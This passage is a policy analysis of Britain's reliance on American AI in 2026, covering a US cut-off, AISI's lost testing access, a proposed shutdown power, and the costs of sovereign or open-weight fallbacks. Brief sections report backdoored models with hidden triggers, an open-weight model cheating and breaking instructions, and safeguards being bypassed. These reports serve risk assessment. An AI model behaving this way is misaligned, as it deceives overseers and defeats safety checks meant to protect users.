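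Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister over the summer. Days before the handover, British diplomats sought to reassure Trump officials that Burnham would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). This was understandable, as Burnham was about to inherit a difficult relationship. But the taxation and regulation of those companies are among the few things Britain could bargain with, and Washington had just refused when Britain asked for a favour. It is not clear whether the diplomats asked for anything in return, such as notice before another cut-off.

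Responsibility for AI within the government also seems to have shifted. When journalists asked about the AI Security Institute (AISI) in September, the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, replied. But *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) still described the institute as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Narayan remained AI minister. At the United Nations, Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue common international safety standards. Those standards would deal with what AI does, so a country that met all of them could still lose its supply of AI.

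### A British power to shut AI down

In September some members of the House of Lords proposed giving the British government a last-resort power to shut down dangerous AI, almost the reverse of what Downing Street had wanted in June. The government rejected the proposal, saying it "cannot simply turn AI off".

The peers made their proposal during a month of unusual alarm about AI. Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic, had resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, responded that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Williamson says he has seen no convincing evidence for percentages like this. In the Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present a private member's bill on 8 September. The bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted, would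 make it illegal to develop superintelligent AI in Britain, and ministers would have to watch for systems that might lead to it and limit them.

To use a shutdown power, ministers would first have to establish that a particular model was dangerous, and then find out where it was running. If it was in a British data centre, they could order the operator to stop it. If it was in Virginia, they could tell British companies and internet providers to block it, but the model would keep working for everyone else, and determined British users would get round the block. If it was an open-weight model, anyone might have a copy, and officials would have to find each one.

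The government's reply is therefore mostly correct about Britain's position, though not about every government's, as the American government had shown in June. But that government was dealing with a company that held the weights itself and had to obey American law. Few frontier developers are in the same position with the British government. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American owner controls the computers on which its models run.

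The reply is weaker as an argument against giving ministers any power at all. Suppose intruders had taken over an AI system in a data centre near Slough and were using it to attack the electricity grid. Ministers would want clear authority to stop that system within minutes, even if they could do nothing about similar ones abroad. It is harder to answer the objection that a data centre serves many customers, so an order to shut it might also stop the tools a hospital depends on. A workable law would have to let ministers stop one system and leave the others running.

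None of this would have helped Britain in June. The table compares the two kinds of protection.

| What happens | A British power to shut AI down | A fallback under British control |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model is running in a British data centre | Ministers can order the operator to stop it | Does nothing about the danger |
| A dangerous model is running abroad | Ministers can try to block British access; the model keeps running | Does nothing about the danger |
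| Washington orders a supplier to stop serving Britain | No use | Some of the work continues |
| Ministers shut down a model that hospitals use | This is what causes the interruption | Helps only if the fallback uses a different model |

The two aims can also conflict. A fallback is valuable because nobody outside can stop it, and a shutdown power would give ministers a way to do so. If hospitals kept a fallback in a British data centre, a British minister's order could reach it more easily than an American order could. Foreign customers, such as a French hospital using a British model, would have the same reason to worry about the British government as Williamson has to worry about the American one.

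### The testers lose their access

Ministers could not use a shutdown power sensibly without knowing which models were dangerous, and it is AISI's job to tell them. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and, for the first time, left the institute out of pre-release testing. Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI but had given similar American organisations access, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

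The institute still had some access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the two are the same model with different levels of safeguards, and Fable 5.1 went on general sale, so a British tester could have opened an account on the first day. But when a safeguard blocks a dangerous request, the tester learns only that the safeguard worked, not what the model could otherwise have done. Measuring that requires the version with fewer restrictions, and AISI needs it before launch if its findings are to change the product.

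Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to bring in more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. These limits on who could use the model after its release do not explain why the testers missed it, because AISI had examined earlier models before launch without being a customer. The Cabinet Office did not explain this either, replying that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

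In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future. These fears looked justified a fortnight later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the bodies with which Anthropic had promised in June to work more closely. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6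 Luna.

An unnamed senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, which Reuters also reported in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This makes some sense, because a model that finds vulnerabilities endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them, and each additional holder is another place it might leak from. But British ministries and hospitals run much of the same software as American ones, and the delay would leave them less time to prepare.

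The official's other reason was that the developers are American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is puzzling, because AISI had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch in June. Jones reports that it also tested OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI rated "critical" for its cybersecurity abilities, in the first week of September. Perhaps the official meant only that American testers go first. If so, the change in September was how long the British had to wait.

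It is also uncertain whether the White House caused the decision on Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request, but the accounts do not give the date of the request, and Anthropic declined to comment. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) later described an order that had prompted Anthropic to hold the model back. The earlier reports describe a request, and none cites a law requiring the companies to comply. Anthropic may not have thought the difference between a request and an order very important after the Commerce Department's action against it in June.

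Developers had always given AISI early access voluntarily, so a company could refuse at any time. In September the White House held up testing, which showed that it could also prevent access when a company might have been willing to grant it. This was a setback for the case Liz Kendall had made as technology secretary in April, when she named expert testing of AI models among the strengths that would give other countries a reason not to cut Britain off.

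On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had lifted the restriction and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Butcher credits Narayan's behind-the-scenes lobbying and says the change covers Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan may have succeeded where Starmer failed because he was asking on behalf of one trusted institute rather than a whole country.

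The news came a day after the Guardian published Williamson's complaint about AI systems that Britain "can't inspect or control". Neither the White House nor the companies immediately confirmed the news when Reuters asked, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reports mention no written guarantee of access, so the White House could presumably make the same request when the next model is ready.

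## What smaller British-owned models could replace

Britain could get a model that nobody abroad can switch off by hosting an open-weight model exactly as its developer released it, adapting one to British needs, or training a new one from scratch. The smaller, nationally owned models that Williamson has in mind could come from adapting or training. On the morning the hospital's American supplier stopped, a model from any of these routes would have kept the summaries coming, provided it was good enough and already running. But the routes differ enormously in cost and in how much of the result Britain would own.

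### Hosting a model as it comes

An organisation that wants to host a model reads the licence and downloads the weights. It keeps its own copy because Hugging Face, the site that distributes most models, is an American company. It then installs serving software, which loads the weights onto the chips and shares the model among users. Popular programs such as vLLM are free and open-source, so nobody can withdraw a copy that is already installed. Testing the model on the organisation's own documents probably takes longest. After that, somebody has to watch for errors and repair the machines for as long as the service runs.

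The number of weights in a model largely determines the hardware it needs. The hospital's model had 70 billion weights, which took up 140 gigabytes and needed two 80-gigabyte chips. Compressed to four bits per weight, it took up 35 gigabytes and fit on one chip. The chips also need working memory, because as a model processes text it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) to avoid calculating them again.

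*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss model of this size, and its design shows how much working memory to expect. Each of its 80 layers stores 2,048 numbers per token, so at two bytes per number the model needs about a third of a megabyte for each token. The first version of Apertus can take in 65,536 tokens at once, or perhaps 100 pages of English, and a document of that length needs about 21 gigabytes. The uncompressed model leaves 20 gigabytes free on two chips, slightly too little for one such document. The compressed model leaves 45 gigabytes free on a single chip, enough for two. If thirty doctors want summaries before the same ward round, the hospital needs more chips or has to queue the requests.

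The strongest open-weight models are far larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the company's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At four bits each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes and require eighteen 80-gigabyte chips, not counting working memory. The model uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each token, according to a report on a Chinese technology site (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). This makes it much faster than its size suggests, but all the weights have to stay in memory because the next token may use different ones.

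A single chip and the computer around it cost tens of thousands of pounds. Kimi would need three standard eight-chip servers, costing perhaps £1 million in total. Few hospitals would buy these for themselves, but the NHS could run one copy of Kimi in a British data centre for many hospitals.

### Adapting an existing model

Adapting a model, usually called fine-tuning, means training it further on examples of the work it will do. Engineers collect requests paired with good answers, train the model on most of them, and use the rest to check whether it has improved on the original. They usually have to repeat this several times.

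A standard rule is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. Two run the text through the model, and the other four work out how to change the weights. If a group of hospitals had 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, adapting a model with 70 billion weights would take 6 × 70 billion × 100 million operations, or 4.2 × 10¹⁹.

Training a model needs more memory than running one, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues could use no fewer than 32 chips in their scaling tests. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 32 of them would finish the training in about 55 minutes. Fifty failed attempts would add only about two days.

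The examples cost far more than the computing. If a clinician spent ten minutes writing or correcting each one, 100,000 would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's full-time work. Teams therefore use fewer examples or get a larger model to write them. But the larger model's supplier may forbid customers to train other models on its answers, so a British team could breach a foreign licence while building its own model.

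The Italian-speaking Swiss canton of Ticino uses a fine-tuned version of Apertus for in-house translation, according to the Swiss AI Initiative, the public research programme behind the model. Translation suits fine-tuning because an office that has employed translators for years already has thousands of good examples in its files.

A British organisation that adapted a foreign model would own its changes, but the original licence would still apply to the rest. Any flaw in the original model would probably remain.

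### Training a model from nothing

Before a team can start the main training run for a new model, it has to collect and clean trillions of words and run many small experiments to settle the design. After the run, it has to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

Apertus has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the total is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer, has 5,448 chips. If each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the training would take about 33 days. Training a model with 8 billion weights on the same text would take about four days.

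These results depend heavily on the assumed speed. Isambard-AI's advertised 21 exaflops works out at almost ten times that speed per chip, which would cut the larger model's training time to three and a half days. The Swiss results are a more realistic check because their supercomputer, Alps, comes from the same manufacturer and uses the same type of Nvidia chip. During the largest runs, each chip processed 723 tokens a second, equivalent to about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the whole run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including breakdowns and restarts. The same chip time on Isambard-AI would take about 68 days, twice as long as the simple calculation suggests, and nobody else could use the machine during that time.

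Dealing with breakdowns was a large part of the work. Storage was too slow at first, a fault in the Linux operating system crashed machines, and a bug in the driver (the software that controls the chips) made performance unpredictable. The team expected something to fail every few hours, so it had the system save its progress regularly. It had also experimented on much smaller models, which led to a design 30–40% more efficient than its original one. The 68-day estimate excludes those experiments and the later training.

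Running 4,096 chips for 90 days uses 8.8 million chip-hours, almost nine times the largest allocation the Sovereign AI fund gave to a start-up. At £2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about £18 million. The chips would use about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost £1.25 million at 25p per kilowatt-hour, though a rental price would already include this.

The Apertus report lists about 100 people, 17 of them in the core team. If the equivalent of 50 people worked full-time for two years, at a cost of £100,000 each per year, staff would add £10 million and bring the total to about £28 million. That is well below the £100 million that Girolami and Wooldridge thought would be too little for a British ChatGPT. But the Swiss drew on a public collection of web text and on staff that universities already employed, and they did not produce a model equal to ChatGPT.

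Frontier models take more computing than this, though less than many people assumed. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the training of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on the post that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

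Isambard-AI would need about 530 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at the assumed speed, and more than 1,000 days at the speed the Swiss achieved. Since Apertus took about a fifteenth as many operations, a national machine is not hopelessly far from the frontier in raw computing. Lack of knowledge is the larger obstacle, because Kaplan credits better methods for how much Anthropic gets out of its computing, and companies keep many of those methods secret.

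Much of that knowledge is about later training. Radar Digital reports from Kaplan's data that the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, because the company had improved the later training. A British team could copy the main Swiss training run exactly and still have most of the difficult work left to do.

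The table compares what each route needs and what would still depend on other countries. The staff numbers for hosting and adapting are rough estimates.

| | Host an open-weight model | Adapt one | Train one with 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | One or two chips for 70 billion weights; at least eighteen for Kimi | The same, plus hours or days on 32 chips | About ten weeks on all of Isambard-AI, then the same as hosting |
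| Staff | Five or six engineers, to cover nights and weekends | A few specialists as well, and people who know the work | About 100 in the Swiss case |
| Foreign chips and software | American chips and drivers | American chips and drivers | American chips and drivers; much of the training software is American too |
| Licence | The developer's terms | The developer's terms still cover the original | Britain's own, subject to the rights in the training data |

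A British team could keep copies of the free training software, including the Nvidia program on which the Swiss built their own, but it could not repair a closed-source driver by itself. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found ways around one memory problem but concluded that only a new driver could fully solve it.

### Apertus after a year

Switzerland has already done roughly what Williamson suggests. Two federal technology universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, made Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They published the code and the means of reconstructing the training data along with the weights, so auditors can examine material that most developers of open-weight models don't release. They also excluded from the training data websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to copy them.

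At its release, Apertus did well against other models whose makers had published everything, especially in less common languages. It was better than Meta's Llama 3.3, a model of the same size, at translating between German and Romansh, Switzerland's least spoken national language. But it was worse at recognising subtly abusive text, scoring 70 on one standard test against Llama's 87. Hernández-Cano and colleagues warned organisations to adapt it to the task and test it further before using it.

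*Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026. Ibrahim says the model has found real uses, but weaknesses on key tasks still make it less competitive. Download counts are a poor measure of use because they can include repeated downloads by automated systems and people who try the model once and give up.

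Ticino's translation service is stronger evidence, because a public body is using the model for its own work. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the Apertus team will also receive feedback volunteered by users of Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss company Proton. Frontier companies get such feedback from millions of customers.

The first version of Apertus handled only text. Version 1.5 appeared in July 2026 and can also work with images and sound, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5*. The Swiss AI Initiative lists reasoning and the ability to read longer documents among the new version's other improvements. Leading hosted models had offered all of these features for more than a year. In June the programme had released sixteen much smaller models. It made them by compressing weights and by distillation, in which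 a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

A British hospital could download Apertus, a Swiss model, today without asking permission, because its licence is permissive. A stored copy and a licence of that kind would keep a service running almost as well as British ownership would. With ownership, Britain would also control what goes into the next version and have engineers who know how to build it.

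British efforts so far have been narrower. UK-LLM, a project led by University College London, used Isambard-AI to adapt Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models to reason in Welsh as well as English. Cosine, a start-up supported by the Sovereign AI fund, makes models for coding. Williamson's models for start-ups are still a proposal. If the Turing Institute built them, it could save a good deal of time by starting from the Swiss code and data.

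### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of abilities. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind and scored level with Claude Fable 5. Anyone with enough chips can now own a model that scores as highly on this index as the one Washington switched off in June.

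Other measurements give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months across general abilities between January and May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two estimates agree fairly well, given that the institute was testing different models on different tasks.

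The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model on questions like those in a public test, or accidentally on the questions themselves. A hospital's own records are more like a private test. Someone planning a fallback should probably allow for a gap of at least six months, despite the 93 days in Raschka's comparison.

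All these figures describe the largest open-weight models, which need a room full of equipment, but Williamson is talking about smaller ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less (*Open-weight models*). If that still holds, a British model that matched the best of that size would be up to a year behind. Apertus suggests that a first attempt would be further behind.

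### The questions about Chinese weights

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so an organisation that wants the strongest fallback has to decide whether to trust one. The most common fear, that patients' records will end up in China, is the easiest to deal with. If a hospital runs the model on its own servers and blocks outgoing connections, the records stay there. They would leave only if the hospital used Moonshot AI's hosted service.

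Any program that comes with the weights needs more care. One set of instructions on Kimi's download page turns on a setting that lets code supplied with the model run on the user's computer. Engineers can read that code before they let it run, and they can isolate the machine from the rest of the network.

Nobody can check the weights in the same way. Researchers have trained models to behave normally until a particular phrase appears and then do something harmful, and ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A developer could in principle hide such a trigger in a model that passed every test, and adapting the model afterwards would not necessarily remove it. This risk is small for a tool that writes summaries for a doctor to read, since it can at worst write a bad one, but it would be much larger for a system allowed to change settings on the electricity grid.

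Testers have found more ordinary problems with GLM-5.3. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular found it could carry out multi-stage attacks but also broke instructions and cheated to reach correct answers. That is a good reason not to let it act unsupervised, whichever country it comes from. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, but they also acknowledge that the model can help defenders.

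Weak safeguards endanger the public more than they endanger a hospital whose doctors have no interest in hacking. The problem also extends beyond China. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights of an open model, including Apertus, can train away its safeguards. Chinese developers also differ from one another. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot AI deliberately reduced Kimi's ability to write working attack code before releasing the weights.

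A buyer who still does not want Chinese weights could choose Ergo, which is about three months further behind by Raschka's measure. That gap matters little for most office work.

### Which tasks a smaller model can do

As with withheld updates, the effect of using a year-old model depends on the task. A hospital that uses one for summaries loses little, but a team that uses one to defend a network is at a disadvantage against attackers with a newer model.

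In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, the newsletter Interconnects makes a similar distinction based on cost. It predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive work. It also argues that an open model brings large savings once it can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

The table applies this to the areas Williamson named. "Smaller" means up to about 70 billion weights, and the table assumes that a person checks the results. Direct evidence is uneven, and most of the table is inferred from what the models can do in tests.

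| Area | A smaller model can probably do this now | This still needs a frontier model or a very large open-weight one |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Summarise records, draft letters and translate leaflets | Work through a difficult diagnosis from notes, scans and test results |
| Infrastructure | Sort fault reports, search manuals and write up inspections | Find unknown vulnerabilities in the software that runs a plant |
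| Defence and national security | Translate and summarise documents, including on a ship with no connection | Protect networks from an enemy who has the newest models |

Healthcare probably has the most work that a smaller model could take over. Some AI already used in hospitals, such as tools that help read chest X-rays, is specialised software that can be far smaller than a language model. Ibrahim (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in Switzerland*, expected generative AI in hospitals to be one of the main Swiss developments of 2026, but this forecast is not clinical evidence.

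Some patients' records run to hundreds of pages, and the first version of Apertus could take in only about 100. The hospital would have to split a long record, summarise the parts and combine the results, and might lose a detail whose importance only becomes clear from another part. Medical images are harder still. In a test of visual reasoning that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones, and Epoch AI found that the top scores had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. At that pace, a model from the previous year may be close to useless.

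In infrastructure, smaller models fall furthest short on cybersecurity. Software companies often publish the fix for a flaw before users receive it, and an attacker who studies the fix can work out what the flaw was. Epoch AI showed in October that GLM-5.3 could do this with the Firefox browser and produce working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so British companies already have to defend themselves against attackers who use it, and a much weaker model would not find the flaws first.

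A very large open-weight model might replace a withdrawn American one. In December, AISI found that Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, the more restricted of the two models withdrawn in June, at breaking into three new simulated networks. Neither could complete AISI's hardest network, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports. But CAISI, the American testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. A British security team that lost access to those models could use a large Chinese model as a second-best fallback,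 and no British model comes close to replacing the Chinese one.

Defence is the hardest area in which to judge what a smaller model could do, because armed forces publish little about how well their AI works. A ship or vehicle that has to operate without a connection needs a model that runs on board. Its crew's alternative to a smaller model would be no AI at all, which is easier to improve on than Claude.

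A hospital has to set a stricter test. Suppose its American model omits an allergy from one summary in 1,000, and the fallback omits one from five in every 1,000. Doctors might accept the worse model for a fortnight if they knew about the difference and checked allergies themselves, but not for years. The hospital can measure both error rates in advance by running the two models on the same records, though with errors this rare it would need several thousand records to distinguish the rates reliably.

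## Proposals and objections, October to December 2026

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave a speech at Imperial College London two days after the Guardian published Williamson's interview. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that Britain must build "machines that serve us" and leave humans in charge. He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that the factory inspectorate of 1833 began with only four inspectors. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws, and promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

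Inspectors would help with Williamson's complaint about AI that nobody in Britain can examine, but not with the one about AI that others can switch off. A factory inspector could punish a mill owner for breaking the rules but could not reopen a mill that its owner had closed.

Narayan also warned that no country can be "an isolated island" when developers distribute increasingly capable models openly. These models are also the best fallback currently available to a British hospital. If governments agreed to restrict their release, Britain might be safer from attackers but would have fewer models to turn to if a foreign order cut off the ones it uses.

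### The call for a sovereignty plan

Narayan had received a more practical proposal in July from the Council for Science and Technology, which had called for a national centre for research on algorithms in 2013. The government published the council's letter on 19 October. Koopman (2026) reported in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* that the council feared Britain would buy a great deal of AI and have little say in how it develops. The council made four recommendations.

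It wanted the government to map the country's AI infrastructure and form "a clear view of where national capability matters, where dependence is acceptable". Ministers cannot choose what to protect without such a map. It would be more useful if it started from public services and recorded which model each one uses, who could stop that model and how long staff could manage without it. A list of British data centres and start-ups would be of limited use for this.

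The council also wanted a single official to coordinate investment decisions, and it called for more investment in skills, research, data and public trust. The official could start work quickly, but the investment would take years to produce anything that could run a service.

The council's remaining recommendation, the closest to what Williamson wants, is that ministers test British models in public services, including healthcare and national security, and give these trials time on the national supercomputers. EconoTimes adds that Britain would keep "trusted access" to the leading models. The council also asked ministers to consider an open-source British model that the Turing Institute had proposed, so the institute's idea had reached the government's advisers more than two months before Williamson's interview. A hospital could keep a copy of such a model permanently, but the model would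 give Britain little bargaining power because foreigners could keep copies too.

Neither Koopman nor EconoTimes reports a government reply.

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked for something similar in a report of 7 July, calling for an "over-arching plan" for technology sovereignty, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*. The previous government had sorted technologies by whether Britain should own them, collaborate on them or simply have access to them, but Labour had not mentioned that framework in any of its publications. Keir Starmer, then the outgoing prime minister, objected that publishing a list of technologies that needed investment would mean "telegraphing our specific vulnerabilities to hostile actors".

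He had a point about keeping the details secret, since a blackmailer could use a list of hospitals that have no second supplier. But the government already publishes a National Risk Register based on a classified assessment, and it could treat dependence on AI the same way. The need for secrecy is also no reason to avoid making the list.

The trade body UKAI called the government's approach too fragmented and asked for a unified plan in the autumn Budget, according to *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* (Woollacott, 2026). City AM, which published Koopman's article, also reported that technology chiefs had urged Andy Burnham to spend £20 billion on sovereign AI, forty times the Sovereign AI Unit's budget. Some of that money would presumably go to their own companies.

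### Burnham on human control

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the MPs who chair Commons select committees, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out what he meant. He fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little or no human involvement. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency, with four guardrails:

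- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The statement does not mention losing access to foreign AI. Burnham wants humans to control AI, but Williamson also cares which country those humans answer to. The June order would have satisfied the first guardrail, because American officials thought something had gone wrong with Fable 5 and stepped in. An agreement that encourages governments to intervene could therefore make cut-offs more common. The compact could reduce that danger by requiring governments to warn one another first, when the threat allows, and to let essential services keep an older model in the meantime.

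Burnham may be reluctant to raise this with Washington. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. If Burnham needs American support for a safety agreement, he has less freedom to quarrel over access.

Most of the money in the statement is for defence against attacks. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours and would extend the rules to data centres. These measures could stop a criminal from disabling a hospital's AI. But none of the measures Burnham described would replace a model that a supplier withdrew on its own government's orders.

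Two of his other decisions could help indirectly. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the coordinator that the council wants could report to it. He also asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he suspected involved AI tools. The reviewers could ask each department which AI systems it depends on, and so compile part of the missing list with little extra work.

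### Cooperation with other countries, and Lagarde's warning

Think tanks have paid more attention to access, and several want Britain to work with other "middle powers", countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that these countries increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so.

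In November the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, described in *Locked in* one camp that would accept dependence on America and negotiate the best terms available. Another camp would spread Britain's reliance over more countries and build British technology that others need. IPPR doubts that Britain alone could control a chokepoint (a part of the supply chain that nobody can do without), even after ambitious reform. It recommends that Britain pool capability with other middle powers until the group is indispensable.

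RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* makes a similar case for working with Canada, which, like Britain, lacks scale and struggles to turn its advantages into working systems. Canadian defence firms can already bid for contracts within a £150 billion European defence programme. If several countries agreed to buy AI together, a British model-maker could likewise sell to many more public-sector customers than Britain alone has.

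The European Union is far larger than either country, yet Christine Lagarde of the European Central Bank fears that China, as well as America, could cut it off too. In June the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access to an American model, so a large market does not guarantee supply. Her warning also weakens the case for playing American suppliers off against Chinese ones, because both could withdraw. Europeans would keep any open-weight models they had already downloaded, but these would become dated.

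Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to keep exit strategies in case they lose an outside technology service that supports their critical functions. Britain could require the same of hospitals that use AI for urgent work, and a ministry could enforce the rule without building its own AI model.

### What each option protects against

Britain could protect a service in at least six ways. In the table's example, a hospital normally uses an American hosted model and adds one protection.

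| Protection | A foreign government orders the supplier to stop | The supplier raises its price or changes its terms | The supplier closes | The supplier's systems fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A British model on British computers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A second hosted supplier | Only if the order does not reach it | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless both use the same cloud |
| A contract guaranteeing service | No | Until the contract ends | Rarely | Compensation at best |
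| Foreign weights held in Britain | Yes for open weights; doubtful for closed ones | Yes, if the licence is permanent | Yes | Yes |
| Computing shared with allies | Yes, if the allies have a model and enough spare chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bargaining power | It may deter the order | Little | No | No |

Contracts are the cheapest option and deal with the most common commercial problems. A hospital can negotiate a fixed price, a year's notice before the supplier retires a model, and help moving its data. But a contract cannot make an American company break American law, so a promise to a British customer would not have kept Anthropic's models running in June.

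A second supplier helps more, but only against events that affect just one of the two. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing the hospital in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year is 1%. If half of each supplier's risk comes from American orders that would cover both, the chance is at least 5%. In June a second American supplier would have been enough, since the order covered only Anthropic. A supplier under another government's law would also help if an American order covered more companies.

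Open weights already stored in Britain protect against most causes of a cutoff, and a hospital can obtain them today. Closed weights are less secure even when run on British machines, the arrangement Woodward and Rogoyski favour for frontier models. American export law can still apply to an American product abroad, so a new order might forbid the British host to keep using the weights. The computer could still run the model, but a host company with American customers would probably switch it off.

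A British model would add little to a stored foreign model of the same quality until the foreign developer stopped releasing new versions. Britain can therefore store foreign weights now and decide separately whether the ability to build successors to those models is worth paying for.

Sharing with allies works better for models than for computers. In July, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) proposed that Britain keep enough computing at home for "critical inference", which means running models for essential services. Any surplus would go to start-ups, universities and technology shared among middle powers. It also backed a proposal by David Eaves of University College London that NATO members make their cloud systems compatible, so they could buy together and avoid depending on a single supplier.

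But in June every country lost the same models at the same time. If five allies shared enough spare computers for one of them, the arrangement would work well after a fire in a single data centre, but after a worldwide cut-off each ally would get only a fifth of what it needed. A model's weights do not have this problem, because every ally can keep a complete copy. Allies could therefore share the cost of training a model while each kept enough computers to run it.

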